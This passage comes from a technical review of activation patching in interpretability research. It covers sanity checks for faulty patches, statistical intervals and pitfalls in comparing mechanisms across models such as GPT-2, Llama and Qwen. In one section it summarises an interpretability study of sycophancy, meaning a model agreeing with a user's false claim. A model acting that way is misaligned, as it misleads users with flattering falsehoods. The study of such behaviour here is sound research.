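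Baroni and colleagues tested that prediction and did not confirm it. They used 480 indirect object prompts with matched token lengths and patched the residual stream before each layer, where the method is known to do badly. They compared the errors in GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm with those in the version that kept LayerNorm and received the same extra training. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over positions and calculated how much smaller the total was without LayerNorm. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so removing LayerNorm made no clear difference.

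This counts against LayerNorm as the main cause of the method's errors. The remaining candidates are the model's other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention and the activation functions in the MLPs. The test covers only one small model, one task and one type of activation. The model may also have become more nonlinear elsewhere as it adapted to the removal, and the comparison would not show this because the other model kept its LayerNorm. Still, there is little reason to expect that fixing the scale would make attribution patching accurate for whole residual stream vectors. Nanda recommends using the method to shortlist activations and then checking the highest-scoring ones with real patches, which remains sensible whatever causes the errors.

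## Control runs that reveal a faulty intervention

A patching script can run without an error message and still copy the wrong state or write it to the wrong place. Control runs whose correct result is known in advance expose most such faults. They need only a few prompt pairs and should come first, because a misplaced patch makes every later result meaningless.

### Three checks with a known answer

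The expected values below follow from how a decoder-only transformer works, so they hold for any behaviour. The checks go in this order:

1. Patch a prompt with its own activations. The logits should not change. If they do, the code reads a state at one layer, position or stage of the computation and writes it at another.
2. Patch from the counterfactual prompt at positions before the first changed token. The effect should be 0, because those positions cannot see later tokens. Any other value suggests that the positions are out of step, for example because padding has shifted one prompt.
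3. Take two prompts of equal length and replace the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position. The effect should be 1 at every layer, and all the logits should match the source run, because the later layers receive exactly what they received there. An effect of 0 usually means that the code never wrote the patch. Other values mean that it wrote only part of the state, or the wrong state.

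In models with several parallel residual streams, the last check has to replace all of them.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested attention-head patching in Llama-3-8B by patching prompts with their own activations. This had almost no effect, so an unstable patch could not explain the flat or negative results when the activations came from other prompts.

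Small deviations can come from rounding. Many experiments use the bfloat16 number format, in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A rounding error of that size matters most when the gap between the two unpatched runs is small. If a deviation disappears at higher precision, rounding caused it.

Each check misses some faults, so a researcher needs all three.

| Fault | Own activations | Unchanged positions | Whole stream |
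|---|---|---|---|
| The code never writes the patch | Passes | Passes | Fails, with an effect of 0 |
| The source run uses the target prompt by mistake | Passes | Passes | Fails, with an effect of 0 |
| The state comes from a neighbouring layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Words are out of line in prompts of equal length | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The script reads the logits at the wrong position | Passes | Passes | Passes |

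The last two faults need separate checks. Comparing token boundaries catches misaligned words, and printing the token at the scored position catches a wrong readout. A wrong readout can occur because some chat tokenisers merge neighbouring whitespace tokens, which silently shifts the position the script measures (Pandey, 2026, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*).

### The StableLM-2 failure

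*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) shows how a faulty patch can look like a strong result. The study uses questions with one right and one wrong answer, such as whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. Marín ran each question twice, once with the right answer appended and once with the wrong one, then copied the residual stream entering one layer from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run and measured what share of the right token's logit the patch restored.

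In StableLM-2 1.6B, average recovery was about 1.0 or higher at every layer, including the first, with 1.13 in the middle layers and 1.01 in the late ones. On control questions, where the obvious cue and the relevant fact favour the same answer, average recovery was 1.38.

Marín traced this to how the code accessed the model's layers. LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B keep their layers in a container called "model.layers", and Marín had checked that the saved states lined up with the layers receiving them. StableLM-2 keeps its layers in "transformer.h", where the index of the saved states did not match the layer receiving the patch, so the code inserted nearly finished states everywhere. Marín excluded the model and wrote a corrected version of the code that saves and writes states through the same mechanism, but left the rerun for later work.

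Patching the model with its own activations would have exposed the mismatch directly, since inserting a nearly finished state at an early layer should change the output even if the state comes from the same prompt. The same control would also have caught another fault that Marín reports. In recent versions of a common software library, the patching code and the library's code for saving states could call each other, which either crashed the run or silently produced invalid numbers.

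Marín was right to exclude StableLM-2, but not for the reasons given. If the two runs differ only in one appended token, as Marín describes, replacing the residual stream at that token turns the wrong-answer run into the right-answer run. Recovery should then be exactly 1 for every question at every layer, so the warning sign is StableLM-2's recovery of 1.38, with a standard deviation of 0.74 across questions. Marín instead argues that a valid patch cannot recover the answer at the first layer and that recovery cannot exceed 1. But this patch should recover the answer even at the first layer, and patches to individual components can exceed 1, as when Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads and got 1.04.

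The two models that Marín kept fail the same test. Average recovery was about 0 in LLaMA-2 and about 0.2 in Mistral, with standard deviations close to 1. Patching only the earlier, identical tokens would give exactly 0 on every question, so it would not explain these results. Marín's sample answers are whole sentences, which may explain them. If the experiment used those answers, the runs differed at several positions, and patching only the last one would not necessarily restore everything. Until the whole-stream check passes, the near-zero results are not good evidence that no single layer is responsible.

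A result that barely varies with depth is also suspicious. In Qwen2 1.5B, Marín compared how far the right and wrong answers moved the model's internal state. The ratio was 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.025, at all four depths reported. Marín attributes the model's flat results to a tokeniser that split some answers, so the script read the wrong token.

### Controlling what the source prompt carries

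A patch that passes these checks copies the right state to the right place, but its effect may still come from something other than the property under study. Quirke's stress test for attention heads addresses this with three controls. In the invented example below, a researcher tests whether a head carries the instruction to add. The target prompt is "What is 8 − 2?", and the researcher measures how much the patch raises the score of "10".

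| Run | Source | Expected result if the head carries addition | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main patch | "What is 8 + 2?" | A clear rise | No sign of transfer |
| Same computation, different wording | "Subtract 2 from 8" | Little or no rise | The patch carries general context |
| Same answer, different computation | "What is 5 × 2?" | A much smaller rise | The patch carries the answer |
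| Matched random patch | A random change of the same size | Little or no rise | Any change of that size has this effect |

Quirke also requires the patch to change which answer ranks first. Otherwise it has shifted the scores without switching the computation.

The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged one task more than the others. With factual recall as a sixth task, 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task had a set of five heads whose removal did this cleanly. A simple classifier could usually identify the task from the selected heads' outputs. Quirke then removed heads and restored their original outputs in the same prompt, which in many cases repaired most of the damage.

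When Quirke copied the heads' outputs into a prompt that required a different computation, none of the heads transferred its original computation, even though the results above would often be enough for a paper to assign them a role. The table lists the cases where restoring outputs at prompt positions repaired most of the damage. "L0H0" means head 0 in layer 0, and the fourth column is the change in the log probability of the source prompt's answer.

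| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired | Change in source answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 | The same-computation control rose more (+1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 | Slightly wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 | No effect |
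| Mistral, dates | Top five | 98% | −0.006 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 | A control had a similar effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | Top five | 83% | +0.088 | A control had a similar effect |

For clock times in Qwen, copying the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely. Copying it from another subtraction prompt, the same-computation control, did so even more, so the first result cannot be counted as a success. Scores for irrelevant answers also rose. This is not very surprising, because the head is in the first layer, where it reads only token embeddings and so mostly reflects which words the prompt contains.

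A random control also weakened the classifier evidence. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well as the selected heads did, so the task information readable from the selected heads does not set them apart.

The failed transfers could mean that the heads carry no reusable instruction, or that the method can't detect one. Quirke tested the method with positive controls, in which the transfer should work. In Qwen, adding a known task vector (an average internal state that encodes a task) raised success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. Quirke also trained a small model from three random starting points. Only one stored the instruction compactly, and in that model the intervention switched the computation in 94% of cases, compared with 33%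 for the strongest random control. Both tests changed the residual stream, so neither shows that patching attention heads can override an explicit instruction.

The full set of controls ran on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 items per task. The head results also lack a complete set of confidence intervals.

### Shuffling the source tokens

Wessel's study of abstract patterns such as ABA uses a different source control. The usual source prompt contains the target's tokens, so a patch could work by carrying those tokens rather than the rule. The shuffled source follows the same rule with entirely different tokens. The table gives accuracy on one-example ABA prompts after copying only the induction heads' outputs.

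| Model | No patch | Matched source | Shuffled source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the shuffled source worked as well as the matched one, which suggests that these heads carry the rule independently of the tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, the shuffled source kept 69% and 52% of the gain, so part of the effect depends on the particular tokens.

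The expected result of this shuffling control depends on what the researcher claims the head does. The effect should survive shuffling if the head carries the rule, but disappear if the head retrieves a specific token. Wessel states a general requirement that the matched source beat both the shuffled source and random heads, but this would count the clearest evidence for an abstract rule in Llama as a failure.

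Wessel's random-head control also shows why comparing against the unpatched run isn't enough. Patching the same number of random heads from outside the circuit lowered Gemma's accuracy but raised Llama's from 59.5% to 66.5%. So if patching the circuit raised Llama's accuracy by 7 points, it would do no better than patching random heads.

### Matching random heads by size

An equal number of random heads may not be a fair control, because researchers often select heads that write large vectors. Removing such a head can change the output a lot regardless of what it writes, partly by changing the scale used in normalisation. Pandey therefore also compared the selected heads with random heads whose output weights have the same norm.

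The study concerns sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. Pandey selected the heads whose outputs changed most between true and false claims, both when the model judged a claim on its own and when a user endorsed it. The table shows how far the logit difference moved after Pandey set each group's outputs to zero. (The text calls this experiment patching, but the figures compare zeroed heads with the unaltered model.)

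| Model | Selected heads | Norm-matched random heads | Random heads, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the selected heads had more than six times the effect of the norm-matched heads, so norm size is a poor explanation for the effect. In Mistral-7B, random heads matched only in number had almost no effect, which made the selected heads look highly specific, but norm-matched heads had about 70% of the selected heads' effect. Pandey concludes that the margins between selected and norm-matched heads rule out norm size as the cause across the six models. That conclusion seems too strong for Mistral, especially since the shifts are reported without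 confidence intervals.

Heads matched on weight norm can still write vectors of different lengths on these prompts. A head with large weights can write little if the values it reads are small or cancel out. Matching the average length of the outputs would be a stricter test, and repeating it with many random sets would show how much the result depends on which set is drawn.

### A passed control excludes one alternative

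The attention heads that Pandey tested in Mistral passed the control for number easily and the control for size only narrowly. Neither result rules out other explanations, such as that the heads respond to the wording of the prompt.

Quirke describes a clearer case involving a set of directions within one Qwen head that seemed to carry the instruction to select the largest or smallest item. Patching these directions shifted the model toward the source prompt's answer more on such tasks than on prompts that shared only surface features. The effect also grew steadily with the strength of the intervention, from 0.067 to 0.222 in log probability. But prompts that reached the same answer by a different computation could produce similar changes. On ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, even the strongest intervention never changed which answer ranked first.

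Reporting which explanation each control rules out is therefore more accurate than saying that an effect "survived controls". A researcher who knows the most likely alternative explanation can run the control for it first. The alternative may be that the head carries general context, if it is in an early layer, or the answer itself, if it is in a late layer.

### Sampling error over prompt pairs

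Even a correct patch gives different results on different prompt pairs. The standard deviation $s$ measures how much the results vary between pairs. The standard error, which is $s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent pairs, measures how uncertain the average result is.

For Mistral, Marín reports an average recovery of 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.96, on 182 questions where an obvious cue favours the wrong answer. If the average covers all 182 questions, its standard error is about 0.07 and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.46. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the average, although Marín treats the spread as a reason to discount the effect. The failed whole-stream check still leaves the average's meaning unclear.

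Bootstrapping is a common way to calculate an interval. The researcher repeatedly draws $n$ pairs from the sample, allowing repeats, averages each draw, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. If many pairs share a template or name, they are not independent, so resampling whole templates or names is better.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers intervals with a formal guarantee. The method requires scores between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance, the average of the sample lies within

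$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 200 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.096. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 pairs.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because every look is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. A simple version widens the margin at 2,000 pairs from 0.030 to 0.070. A more efficient version treats each possible average $m$ as a claim to bet against, with capital

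$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\right)$$

where $Y_t$ is the score of pair $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen before seeing it. If $m$ is the true average, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The method can therefore exclude any $m$ for which it does. For example, if every score is 0.97 and every bet is 0.5, the capital against $m = 0.90$ grows by 3.5% per pair and passes 20 after 88 pairs.

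Asiaee applied this to five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 3 to 13 heads. Each circuit's average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. The betting method required 102 to 118 pairs to establish that a circuit's recovery was at least 0.90. The simpler sequence required 1,875 pairs for the largest circuit and did not establish this bound within 2,000 pairs for the two smallest.

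The guarantee covers only the average of the chosen score over the population of prompts and interventions that the researcher sampled from. It does not establish that the score measures the right thing. The choice of interventions alone can change the result. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping half of the units in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another image, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%.

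Clipping patching recoveries to the required range can also hide a faulty intervention. Asiaee sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, which would turn the impossible 1.38 in StableLM-2 into a perfect score. Clipping can also make noise look like an effect. If half of the pairs score −1 and half score 1, their average is 0 before clipping and 0.5 after. Implementation checks should therefore use the unclipped values, and a paper that clips should report both averages.

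Testing many components at once also requires a correction. Gemma 2-2B has 208 attention heads, so about ten would seem significant at the 5% level even if none had an effect. Asiaee's simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of components. For 144 heads and 200 pairs, this widens the fixed-sample margin from 0.096 to 0.147. Wessel instead randomly flips the signs of the pairs' scores 5,000 times and each time records the largest average among the heads. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of these maxima.

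Results of zero also need a confidence interval. Quirke tried to make Qwen switch between addition and subtraction inside a longer calculation, but the model gave the intended answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. The 95% interval for the true success rate extends to 10.9%, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one.

For any patching result, a paper should report the number of pairs left after filtering, how the researcher chose them, the average with its interval, and the standard deviation. It should also report how many components the researcher tested and whether the sample size was fixed in advance. When a paper compares two components, it should give the interval for the difference between them on the same pairs. That interval is often much narrower than the separate intervals suggest, because pairs that are easy or hard for one component tend to be so for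 the other.

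## Comparing results across models

A researcher can run the same patching protocol on two models and get different results. That outcome might support any of these claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it:

- The two experiments gave different numbers. Confidence intervals are enough to show this.
- The two models process the task differently. This also requires the numbers to mean the same thing in both models.
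- A particular design feature, such as the type of attention, causes the difference. This also requires ruling out everything else that differs between the models.

### Factual recall in 17 models

Meng and colleagues' claim that early-to-middle MLP layers recall facts came from experiments on GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on 17 models: five GPT, three Llama, five Qwen2.5 and four DeepSeek-distilled models. DeepSeek made the distilled models by further training existing Llama or Qwen models on the outputs of its R1 model.

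For each model, they took 100 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and focused on the last token of the subject. They used three interventions:

1. **Restoring.** They added noise to the subject's embeddings, at three standard deviations, then restored the clean output of one attention block or MLP. The effect is the rise in the right answer's probability.
2. **Severing.** They restored the clean state in the noised run, but kept the attention or MLP output at its noised value. If the effect disappears, the restored state was working through that block.
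3. **Zeroing.** They set the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

Restoring had a high effect in the early MLPs of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, whereas in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distilled version the effect was notably high in early attention.

To choose which layers to sever, Choe and colleagues measured how concentrated the restoring effects were, using the Gini coefficient:

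$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |E_i - E_j|}{2L \sum_i E_i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the effect at layer $i$ and $L$ is the number of layers. If all layers contribute equally, $G$ is 0. If one layer of four has an effect of 0.4 and the rest have none, $G$ is 0.75. It would also be 0.75 if that one effect were 0.004, so a high $G$ shows that the effect is concentrated, but not that it is important. In the two Qwen-based models, the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

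The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when they severed the most concentrated layers.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

By this measure, Qwen and Llama are nearly the same, and GPT-2 XL depends most on attention. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing does not suppress attention well enough, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. They therefore used zeroing as a stronger test. Zeroing early MLPs caused a substantial drop in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and zeroing early attention also caused one in the two Qwen-based models.

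They may be right about severing, but zeroing doesn't cleanly settle the disagreement because it changes the intervention, the number of layers and the measure of success all at once. It also measures whether the model's predictions relate to the subject, not whether the model gives the right answer. The argument about other paths applies to every model in the table, so it gives no reason to think that severing hides more in Qwen than in Llama.

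The results are also compatible if early attention in Qwen supplies information about the subject and the MLPs use it to retrieve the fact. Restoring attention would then help because the MLPs recompute from the restored output, and severing the MLPs would remove most of the benefit. Severing attention would do little because the restored state already contains what attention would have supplied. A direct test would restore early attention while holding the later MLPs at their noised outputs. If the effect vanished, that would show that attention works through those MLPs.

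The evidence therefore supports a larger role for early attention in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. It does not show that Qwen stores facts in attention instead of MLPs. Choe and colleagues suggest that people who edit facts in Qwen models should target attention more than MLPs, but the 83.55% figure is a reason to keep MLPs as possible targets.

### Ruling out split names

Busigin and Pinter found that early attention also assembles words that the tokeniser has split, so a model might seem to rely on early attention just because the subjects have several tokens. Choe and colleagues tested this with a second set of 100 prompts whose subjects are single tokens, paraphrasing the prompts so that all the models gave the same predictions. On these prompts, restoring still pointed to early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and the two Qwen-based models still showed more concentration in early attention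 than GPT models did.

The comparison on single-token subjects is the strongest part of the study because it removes the most obvious artefact and uses shared items. However, the study reports only restoring, not zeroing, for these subjects. This gap matters because zeroing early attention stops the last token of a multi-token name from attending to the earlier ones, which could damage recall in any model.

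In all four models, the effect at the token just after the subject was also larger for single-token names than for longer ones. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model can't accumulate enough knowledge about the subject at a single token, so it continues at the next one.

### What "architecture" means here

Choe and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture and compare several design features to find which one is responsible. The table shows their comparison, except for two distilled Qwen models whose values are identical to those of the Qwen models listed.

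| Model | MLP width | Attention heads in total | Grouped-query attention | Vocabulary | Recall concentrated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | No | 50,257 | Early MLPs |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | Yes | 128,256 | Early MLPs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | Yes | 128,256 | Early MLPs |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | Yes | 151,936 | Early attention |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | Yes | 152,064 | Early attention |

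MLP width does not explain why Qwen's results differ from Llama's, because both Qwen values lie between the two Llama values. The number of attention heads does not explain it either, because the Qwen models have both the fewest and the most. Nor does grouped-query attention, which Llama and Qwen share. Vocabulary size separates the groups, but Choe and colleagues discount it because Llama's vocabulary is close in size to Qwen's, yet its results resemble GPT-2's. They conclude that no single factor explains the pattern and suggest that a combination of design choices and training does.

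That conclusion leaves little reason to call the difference architectural. Any feature unique to the Qwen models, such as their training data, optimiser settings or the way their tokeniser splits names, would distinguish these rows as well as vocabulary does.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests. Eight of the 17 are Qwen-based, but for the claim about architecture they are closer to one case than to eight, because three began as Qwen models before distillation and the other five come from a single release by one developer. Choe and colleagues found that the distilled models, including the one based on Llama, generally resemble the models they were made from, so whatever causes the contrast was probably in place before distillation.

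Results also vary within model families. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoring pointed to early MLPs, as in the other Llama models, but zeroing pointed to early attention. In GPT-2 Large, restoring showed a significant role for early attention. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results under zeroing. Across the Qwen family, restoring showed contributions from both attention and MLPs, a weaker contrast than between the two small models in the main comparison. Overall, Qwen2.5 models tend to show larger early-attention effects under this protocol.

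### Steering vectors in 36 models

Interventions that add a vector to the residual stream also give very different results across models. One kind, the function vector, is meant to replace the examples in a prompt. To make one for antonyms, a researcher runs the model on prompts with ten example pairs, averages the outputs of selected attention heads, and sums these averages. A task vector is simpler. It is the whole hidden state at one layer, taken from a prompt with examples. Both then go into a prompt without examples:

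$$h \leftarrow \alpha h + \lambda v$$

A function vector intervention sets $\alpha$ to 1 and adds the vector $v$ with strength $\lambda$. A task vector intervention sets $\alpha$ to 0 and $\lambda$ to 1, which makes it an ordinary activation patch.

The original studies used only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as antonyms, past tenses and translation. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which accuracy with the vector reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

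| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

At the 90% level, more than half of the successes with function vectors appeared only after the search. The default covers two head counts per layer at a strength of 1. The search covers eight head counts and eight strengths, or 64 combinations per layer. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. A researcher who used the usual 16 heads would have reported that the method fails in Mistral.

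The search figures are also biased upward, because they take the best result over all settings and each test has only 50 word pairs. A setting with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60% or more on 50 pairs about one time in ten, so the best of many settings will often look better than it is.

The effect of instruction tuning depended on the method. Tuned models did better than base models with function vectors, on average, and worse with task vectors. Someone who tried only one method could conclude that tuning makes tasks easier to transfer, or harder, depending on which method they chose.

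Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the number of layers, heads or key-value heads, the vocabulary, hidden size, attention type, activation function or context length. However, Gemma 2 9B, which was trained by distillation, behaved unusually in a related analysis. They acknowledge that all the models differ in data and optimisation. With 14 families and so many features, a comparison of released models could easily miss a real architectural effect.

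### When steering depends on ability

The simplest explanation for a failed vector is that the model can't do the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors for 12 tasks in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each vector is the average difference between the model's states on prompts with and without examples. Within each model, accuracy without examples or steering correlated with accuracy after steering, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

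The models differed most in naming the category a word belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog". Steering reached 90.2% in Gemma's base version and 8.5% in Llama's. Nadaf interprets this as a difference in competence, not in whether vectors can carry the task.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a vector did nothing, accuracy would be the same before and after steering, and the correlation between them would be 1. Steering raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, so the vectors worked, but the final accuracy still depends partly on the starting accuracy. With only 12 tasks, the coefficient of 0.72 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.25 to 0.92. The correlation compares tasks within one model, so it does not directly show why two models differ on the same task. It would be more informative to compare the gain from steering on prompts where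 both models start at a similar accuracy.

Nadaf also reports a difference between models that ability does not explain. The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and output weights to an intermediate state to show which tokens it already favours. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for object colours raised the share of prompts with the right answer among the lens's top ten tokens from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the base version of Llama, the vector for capitals produced the right answer 88% of the time, but the lens showed that answer for at most 7.8% of prompts at any intermediate layer. Nadaf proposes that vectors write the answer into Mistral's residual stream but alter later processing in Llama and Gemma.

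This may be right, but the study chose the strength and layer separately for each model. A longer vector, or one added nearer the output, could leave a more visible trace even if the mechanism is the same. Repeating the analysis with the same relative length and depth in all three families would test that.

### Other explanations for a difference

The table lists explanations to rule out before concluding that two models work differently.

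| Explanation | How it creates a difference | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Different surviving prompts | Each model keeps the items it answers correctly | Compare the models on shared items |
| Ability | One model barely does the task | Match items by unpatched logit difference |
| Metric scale | The same rise is a different share of each model's gap | Report raw and normalised effects |
| Corruption | The same noise damages one model more | Report both unpatched runs, and repeat with replaced tokens |
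| Tuning | Default settings suit the model they came from | Give every model the same search |
| Depth windows | Five layers are 31% of one model and 10% of another | Also match the share of layers |

Different surviving prompts can produce a difference even if the two models have identical mechanisms. If $P(z)$ is the share of items of type $z$ and $E(z)$ is the effect on that type, the average effect is

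$$\bar{E} = \sum_z P(z)\,E(z)$$

Suppose that in both models a patch has an effect of 0.6 on well-known facts and 0.2 on obscure ones. If 80% of the first model's surviving facts are well known, but only 40% of the second model's are, the average effect is 0.52 in the first model and 0.36 in the second. Choe and colleagues do not say whether all 17 models shared the same 100 facts in the main experiment.

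The mix of tasks can even reverse a correlation. Nadaf tested whether vectors from two differently worded prompts transfer better when they point in similar directions. In Mistral, the correlation was negative when all tasks were pooled, but in the instruction-tuned version, the average correlation within a task was positive (0.139). The pooled result mainly reflected which tasks were easy.

Choe and colleagues measure a raw rise in probability, and a different scale can rank models differently. In a hypothetical example, noise lowers the right answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.1 in one model and from 0.3 to 0.1 in another. Restoring attention raises it to 0.24 in the first and 0.20 in the second. The raw effect is larger in the first model (0.14 against 0.10), but the second recovers a larger share of the lost probability (50% against 20%).

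This can't explain the main contrast between Qwen and Llama. Within one model, attention and MLP effects are measured from the same noised run, so dividing both by the same gap does not change which is larger. The corruption method is a more serious concern. Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL was clear when they added noise to the subject but barely visible when they replaced the subject with another. Repeating the comparison with replaced subjects would show whether the contrast depends on noise.

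A metric can also favour the model on which researchers developed a method. DoLa, another method that Da Silva and colleagues tested, compares a model's predictions at different layers to favour factual answers. Its original study used Llama 1 and added up scores that were not proper probabilities. With these scores, one measure of truthfulness rose from 0.41 to 0.64. When Da Silva and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities, the measure rose only to 0.52, and most of the other models they tested improved little or not at all.

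### What a shared benchmark standardises

The MIB benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) removes some of these differences by fixing the prompts and counterfactuals. Its indirect object identification task also uses names that are single tokens in all the models tested. A private test set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so a method can't score well just by fitting the public examples.

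The benchmark also fixes how to score a circuit. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference when only the circuit $C$ keeps its original activations, $m(N)$ is that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is that of a model with every component replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Published circuits vary in size, so the benchmark scores each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It then computes two summary scores from the curve of $f$ against circuit size. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher when circuits include components that help the model perform. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower when circuits match the full model more closely. If $f$ is 1.2 at every size, the first score is 1.2, which is better than the full model's score of 1, but the second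 is 0.2, the same as if $f$ were 0.8 at every size.

These rules make methods comparable within a model, which is the benchmark's purpose, but they help less with comparing models, because the models' abilities still differ widely. The table gives accuracy without examples.

| Model | Indirect object | Simple multiple choice | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 92% | 95% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 100% | 74% |
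| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% |

The largest model is the worst at identifying indirect objects, so it isn't safe to infer ability from size. Tokenisers also limit the comparison, and Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuits because both models split numbers into digits.

If one method fails to find a compact circuit in a model, the model may still have one. For indirect objects, a gradient-based method found circuits in both GPT-2 small and Qwen with a distance of 0.03 from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. Exact patching, which tests edges one at a time, reached 0.02 in GPT-2 small but only 0.49 in Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that effects measured one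 edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

### Where models agree

These studies also found many similarities between models. Severing early MLPs substantially reduced the effect in all the model families that Choe and colleagues tested. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested. In all six of Nadaf's models, steering produced correct past tenses at least 82% of the time and correct plurals at least 84% of the time, and vectors transferred about as well between different styles of prompt as within one style. Mo and colleagues' patching results for drug names showed the same pattern in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

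In the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right option and then retrieving its letter. To test this, they trained a method to find the part of a hidden state that represents the position, and replaced that part with its value from a counterfactual. Because the counterfactual changed both the order and the letters, copying the position should give a different answer from copying the letter. At the best layer, Gemma and Qwen gave the answer predicted for copying the position in 96% of cases, and Llama did so in 93%.

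Copying the whole state instead reproduced the counterfactual's letter in 100% of cases at each model's best layer, for all three models. This agreement between the models is much less informative, because copying the last position's state near the output works in any model.

When models differ in size, data and tokeniser, agreement between their results is usually easier to interpret than disagreement. Agreement suggests that none of these features matters much for the result, whereas any of them could explain a difference. But results can also agree because all the experiments share a flaw. If noise exaggerates the role of MLPs, for example, it could do so in all 17 models. Agreement is therefore most convincing when it also holds across different corruption methods.

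### Designing a fairer comparison

The following design addresses most of the problems above.

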